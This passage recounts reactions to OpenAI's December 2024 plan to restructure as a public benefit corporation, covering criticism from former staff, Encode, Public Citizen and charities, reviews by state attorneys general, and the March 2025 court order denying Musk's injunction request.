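Not For Private Gain proposed a sensible test, under which the outcome would be welcome if the shares and warrant together matched the expected value of the nonprofit's old rights under the financial projections OpenAI had shown investors. It called this unlikely, but said it could not be checked without the details of the caps and the warrant. It also warned that the warrant would reward the Foundation for rapid growth, which might bias its safety committee towards releasing models too soon.

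## First reactions, December 2024 to March 2025

People had been arguing about the plan for three months when OpenAI published its post on 27 December 2024. Reporters had revealed most of the main terms in September, Elon Musk had asked a federal court to block the change, and Meta had written to California's attorney general. Some of the best-known objections were therefore responses to the leaks rather than the post.

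OpenAI announced the plan in the quiet week between Christmas and New Year, and the explanations for that timing are guesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) suggested that OpenAI might have been trying to calm concerns about its commercial ambitions, because The Information had just reported that its contract with Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. OpenAI may also have wanted to describe the plan in its own words before 14 January, when a judge was due to hear Musk's request.

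### The nonprofit's smaller role

Two former OpenAI employees had criticized the plan by 28 December. Jan Leike, a safety researcher who left for Anthropic in May 2024, wrote that it was "not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI." He thought it abandoned OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, leaving the nonprofit to run "much less ambitious charitable initiatives" in health care, education and science.

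Leike suggested that the nonprofit should instead support AI governance, research on safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and efforts to soften AI's effects on jobs. This would have kept its spending much closer to its charitable purpose, but the nonprofit still couldn't have made OpenAI use the safety research it paid for. The OpenAI Foundation's later programmes on jobs and AI resilience are closer to Leike's list than to the list in the post.

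Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, was more concerned about the company. He saw "red flags" in the proposal and said OpenAI had not answered basic questions about governance, such as how it would distribute voting rights. He also worried that a rich nonprofit would give the PBC too much freedom to become a "normal company".

Brundage thought that the company's decisions about pricing and safety, and not only the nonprofit's work, had to serve the mission. Otherwise, managers deciding whether to charge poorer users less or hold back a model for more safety tests might say that the nonprofit already looks after the public and that their job is to earn the money it gives away. His point is a good reply to OpenAI's plan to "equip each arm to do its part", because most of OpenAI's effect on the world comes from its products, however much the nonprofit gives away.

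The Decoder reported no reply from OpenAI to either of them. On an AI safety forum, one commenter was much ruder about the post but raised similar questions, including whether OpenAI would keep its promise to help a safer rival and whether it had to end the nonprofit's oversight entirely.

### The loss of control

Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI safety, asked the court for permission to file an amicus brief, an outsider's argument meant to help the court decide a case, in support of part of Musk's request. The court stamped Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) on 27 December, the day of OpenAI's post. Encode's brief cites the post, but its lawyers had probably written most of the brief before the post appeared. One of the lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, later co-wrote the Not For Private Gain letters.

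Encode made three main arguments in its brief. The first was that the public has a strong interest in AI safety. Encode cited Altman's signature on a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and a 2023 Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The survey is evidence that people worry about AI, but not that they think a charity should control it.

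Encode argued that the plan would weaken specific protections. A PBC's directors owe no duty to the public, and Encode asked how a company that had to seek returns for investors could legally stop competing with a rival and help it. Encode exaggerated the legal problem, because a PBC's directors are allowed to put the public benefit first, although they don't have to.

Encode had a stronger argument about a less familiar protection, the nonprofit board's power to cancel investors' equity. OpenAI had recently published text messages from October 2022 in which Altman told Musk that the capped-profit structure "also lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". A corporation's board can't normally cancel ordinary shares this way, and OpenAI had not proposed a replacement for the power.

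The last argument is that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of AGI. Encode supported this by citing Altman's 2023 remark to Wired that AGI would "get built exactly once". That remark is hard to reconcile with the December post, in which OpenAI described its mission as continuous.

Musk's side consented to Encode's brief, but OpenAI and Microsoft refused. Encode said nobody involved in the case had written or funded it, and the judge accepted the brief.

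Encode (2024) announced the brief on 29 December with statements from several supporters. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the nonprofit's board was "giving up its own reason for existing" by surrendering the ability to stop OpenAI from endangering humanity. He also objected to letting investors' profit-and-loss calculations alone decide whether humanity survives. His second objection is weaker, because a PBC's directors must consider more than investors' profits.

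### The precedent for other start-ups

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, supported Encode for a different reason. He said that OpenAI had made safety promises and received tax and other benefits as a nonprofit, and that letting it "tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient" would send a very bad message to others in the field.

Meta had made a similar argument before the post. Reuters' *Meta urges California attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit* (2024), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Meta wrote to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, on 12 December. Meta warned of "seismic implications for Silicon Valley" if start-ups could have the advantages of nonprofit status until they were about to become profitable.

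The tax benefits were probably small compared with OpenAI's later value. Even if donors had deducted all $137 million of their cash gifts at a tax rate of 40%, the public would have lost about $55 million in revenue. The for-profit's investors could not deduct their investments as charitable gifts. But nonprofit status also helped OpenAI recruit researchers and win trust when it had little else to offer, and those advantages are much harder to value in dollars.

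Meta had an obvious interest in slowing down a competitor, but Hinton did not, and the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. A future start-up could copy OpenAI's path if doing so cost only the value of its early tax breaks. The usual safeguard is the rule that a charity's assets must keep serving its purpose, so this objection again raises the questions of whether the nonprofit would receive enough and whether it could sell control at all.

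### Who should receive the money

Public Citizen had been asking regulators to act for almost a year. In January 2024, two months after Altman's dismissal and return, Weissman's *Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI’s Nonprofit Status* urged Bonta to investigate whether to dissolve the nonprofit. Public Citizen argued that if the nonprofit had abandoned its purpose, California law would require Bonta to seek to dissolve it and put its assets to charitable use elsewhere. Weissman's main evidence was Altman's return, which he said showed that for-profit interests had won.

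In *As OpenAI Goes For-Profit, ‘Conflicted and Compromised’ OpenAI Nonprofit Cannot Be Allowed*, Public Citizen later called for the restructuring to include a payment of at least $30 billion, and possibly much more, to a new charity that would promote AI safety and access. It was responding to press reports that the existing nonprofit would get the money, so it probably wrote before OpenAI's post.

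Public Citizen's minimum matched the figure that the *Financial Times* reported for the nonprofit's stake in January 2025. At that valuation, its main disagreement with OpenAI would have been over who should receive the money. Most other critics wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the company, but Public Citizen did not trust the nonprofit with control or the money.

Public Citizen kept to this position after the announcement. In a later release, it criticized a proposal that it said would effectively give OpenAI two classes of shares and protect the company's managers from accountability. The proposal was probably the reported idea of giving the nonprofit special voting rights. Public Citizen thought the nonprofit's board answered to the managers it was supposed to oversee, though people who trusted the board could see those votes as a safeguard.

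On 29 January 2025, a coalition of California foundations and nonprofits responded to OpenAI's announcement by asking Attorney General Bonta to take immediate legal action to protect the nonprofit's assets, which it said might be worth as much as $157 billion (San Francisco Foundation, *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets*, 2025). That figure was investors' valuation of the whole for-profit, including the parts that belonged to investors and employees, so it was an upper limit on the value of what the nonprofit owned.

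Fred Blackwell, who runs the San Francisco Foundation, said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*, published in April 2025, that the coalition did not oppose a conversion as such. A large enough payment to a truly independent charity might have satisfied the coalition, whereas Encode had told the court that no payment would be enough.

OpenAI responded more to the charities than to its other critics, although its response took longer than ten weeks. In its May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI cited its increased contact with nonprofits and its new advisory commission, and said it had consulted civic leaders before deciding to leave the nonprofit in control. It blamed much of the hostility on Musk, whom it accused of "a campaign of harassment and misinformation".

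### The few public defences

Few if any people outside OpenAI seem to have publicly defended the whole plan in these ten weeks. Several defended parts of it, mostly because they thought it would help OpenAI raise money. Ghaffary reported that investors were thought to prefer a simpler for-profit structure, but that the change could raise questions about the mission. Hays described the existing structure as convoluted and an obstacle to fundraising. The analyst Gil Luria called the change a critical step for raising more capital.

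The Decoder defended OpenAI against the charge that it was hiding greed behind its mission. It wrote that under Altman, the company had always been open about needing revenue to pay for expensive research. This is mostly fair, but OpenAI had promised in 2019 that the nonprofit would stay in charge.

The legal form drew less criticism. Michael Dorff told Engadget that companies become PBCs all the time, although he later signed Not For Private Gain's April 2025 letter against ending nonprofit control. None of these people explained why the nonprofit should give up control, the part of the plan that most needed defending.

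The plan did have supporters. The investors who put money into OpenAI in October 2024 had already made their views clear in their contracts, and they had little to gain from arguing with charities in public. OpenAI's lawyers also had a sensible argument against the court order Musk wanted. According to Fortune (2025), they said it would "debilitate OpenAI's business" and its mission, to the benefit of Musk and his own AI company. If a judge had stopped the restructuring and later ruled for OpenAI, the company could not have recovered the lost time.

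### The attorneys general

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings disclosed her review to the court in an amicus brief, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). Musk's side replied that her review was welcome but late, and that it could not protect the plaintiffs' interests, according to Law360's *Musk Says Delaware’s Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025).

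The review by Delaware Attorney General Jennings probably affected the plan more than Musk's request for a court order did, although Musk was right that she would not be representing him, a donor with a competing company. In October 2025 Jennings said OpenAI had changed its proposal after "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta.

The Markup (2025) reported on 23 January that California had also written to OpenAI seeking answers by 8 January, and that OpenAI gave no answer on the record. Musk had wanted Attorney General Rob Bonta to join his lawsuit as a plaintiff. When Bonta did not respond, Musk named him as a defendant instead.

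### The March 2025 ruling

Musk had asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop OpenAI from restructuring until the case was decided. OpenAI called the request "just another evidence-free effort to harass a competitor", according to Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the request on 4 February. A wildfire that destroyed the house of Musk's lawyer had delayed the hearing.

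The judge was sceptical of Musk. She called the case "billionaires vs. billionaires", said it was a "stretch" to claim that he would suffer irreparable harm, and wondered why he had given OpenAI so much money "on a handshake". But Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025) reports that she said "something is going to trial in this case".

On 4 March she rejected all four parts of the request. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) gives quite different reasons for each:

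| What Musk's side wanted to stop | Main reason the judge refused |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft allegedly telling investors not to fund rivals | Almost no evidence beyond news articles |
| People holding roles at both OpenAI and Microsoft | The last such overlap had ended months before Musk's side added the claim |
| OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit, or the transfer of its important assets | Unclear whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust |
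| Deals in which OpenAI's directors had a financial interest | Neither Musk nor his co-plaintiff Shivon Zilis had the right to sue over them |

The court's refusal to stop the conversion provides the most information about the December 2024 plan. To get an injunction, Musk had to show that he would probably win at trial, that waiting would cause irreparable harm, that fairness favoured an order, and that an order would serve the public interest. Federal courts in the western United States can accept a weaker showing on one of these if another is very strong.

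Musk claimed that his donations, worth more than $44 million, had created a charitable trust, which would have meant OpenAI could use the money only for the purpose he had attached to it. He had no contract or gift agreement, so he relied on emails. In September 2017 he had told OpenAI's leaders that he would stop funding them until they firmly committed to staying a nonprofit. Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

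OpenAI responded with evidence that Musk had considered turning it into a for-profit himself. Gonzalez Rogers found his emails "highly suggestive" but not enough for an injunction, and called his chances of winning this claim "a toss-up".

She was much more sympathetic to Musk's side on the other questions, provided that a trust existed. Preventing a breach of the trust would then be in the public interest, and fairness would favour Musk's side, because Altman and Greg Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion causes "significant and irreparable harm". This resembles Hinton's and Meta's objection, although she was considering tax deductions for donors rather than OpenAI's wider advantages. In a footnote she added that Musk's recent bid for OpenAI's assets undermined his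 claim of irreparable harm.

Lawyers for both sides said they were pleased, according to The Washington Times (2025). Joseph Grundfest of Stanford, quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), understood the judge to mean that there "might well be a serious flaw" in OpenAI's plan. This reading goes a little too far, because the judge did not examine the plan's terms, such as the PBC form or the price of the nonprofit's shares, and her concerns depended on a trust that might not exist.

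The judge decided that, for this request, Musk had the right to sue as the person who had supposedly created the trust, but she doubted whether he had created one. Some commentators nevertheless thought she would have stopped the conversion if his right to sue had been clear.

The attorneys general could enforce the purpose in the nonprofit's own certificate of incorporation without settling that question, regardless of what Altman had written to Musk in 2017. Most of their case would therefore have remained intact if Musk lost his. Even if he won, the ruling would not have established how much the nonprofit should be paid for giving up control.

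Gonzalez Rogers offered to hold an early trial in the autumn of 2025 on the conversion, because of the public interest and the "potential for harm if a conversion contrary to law occurred". The trial did not begin until the spring of 2026, after OpenAI had replaced the plan.
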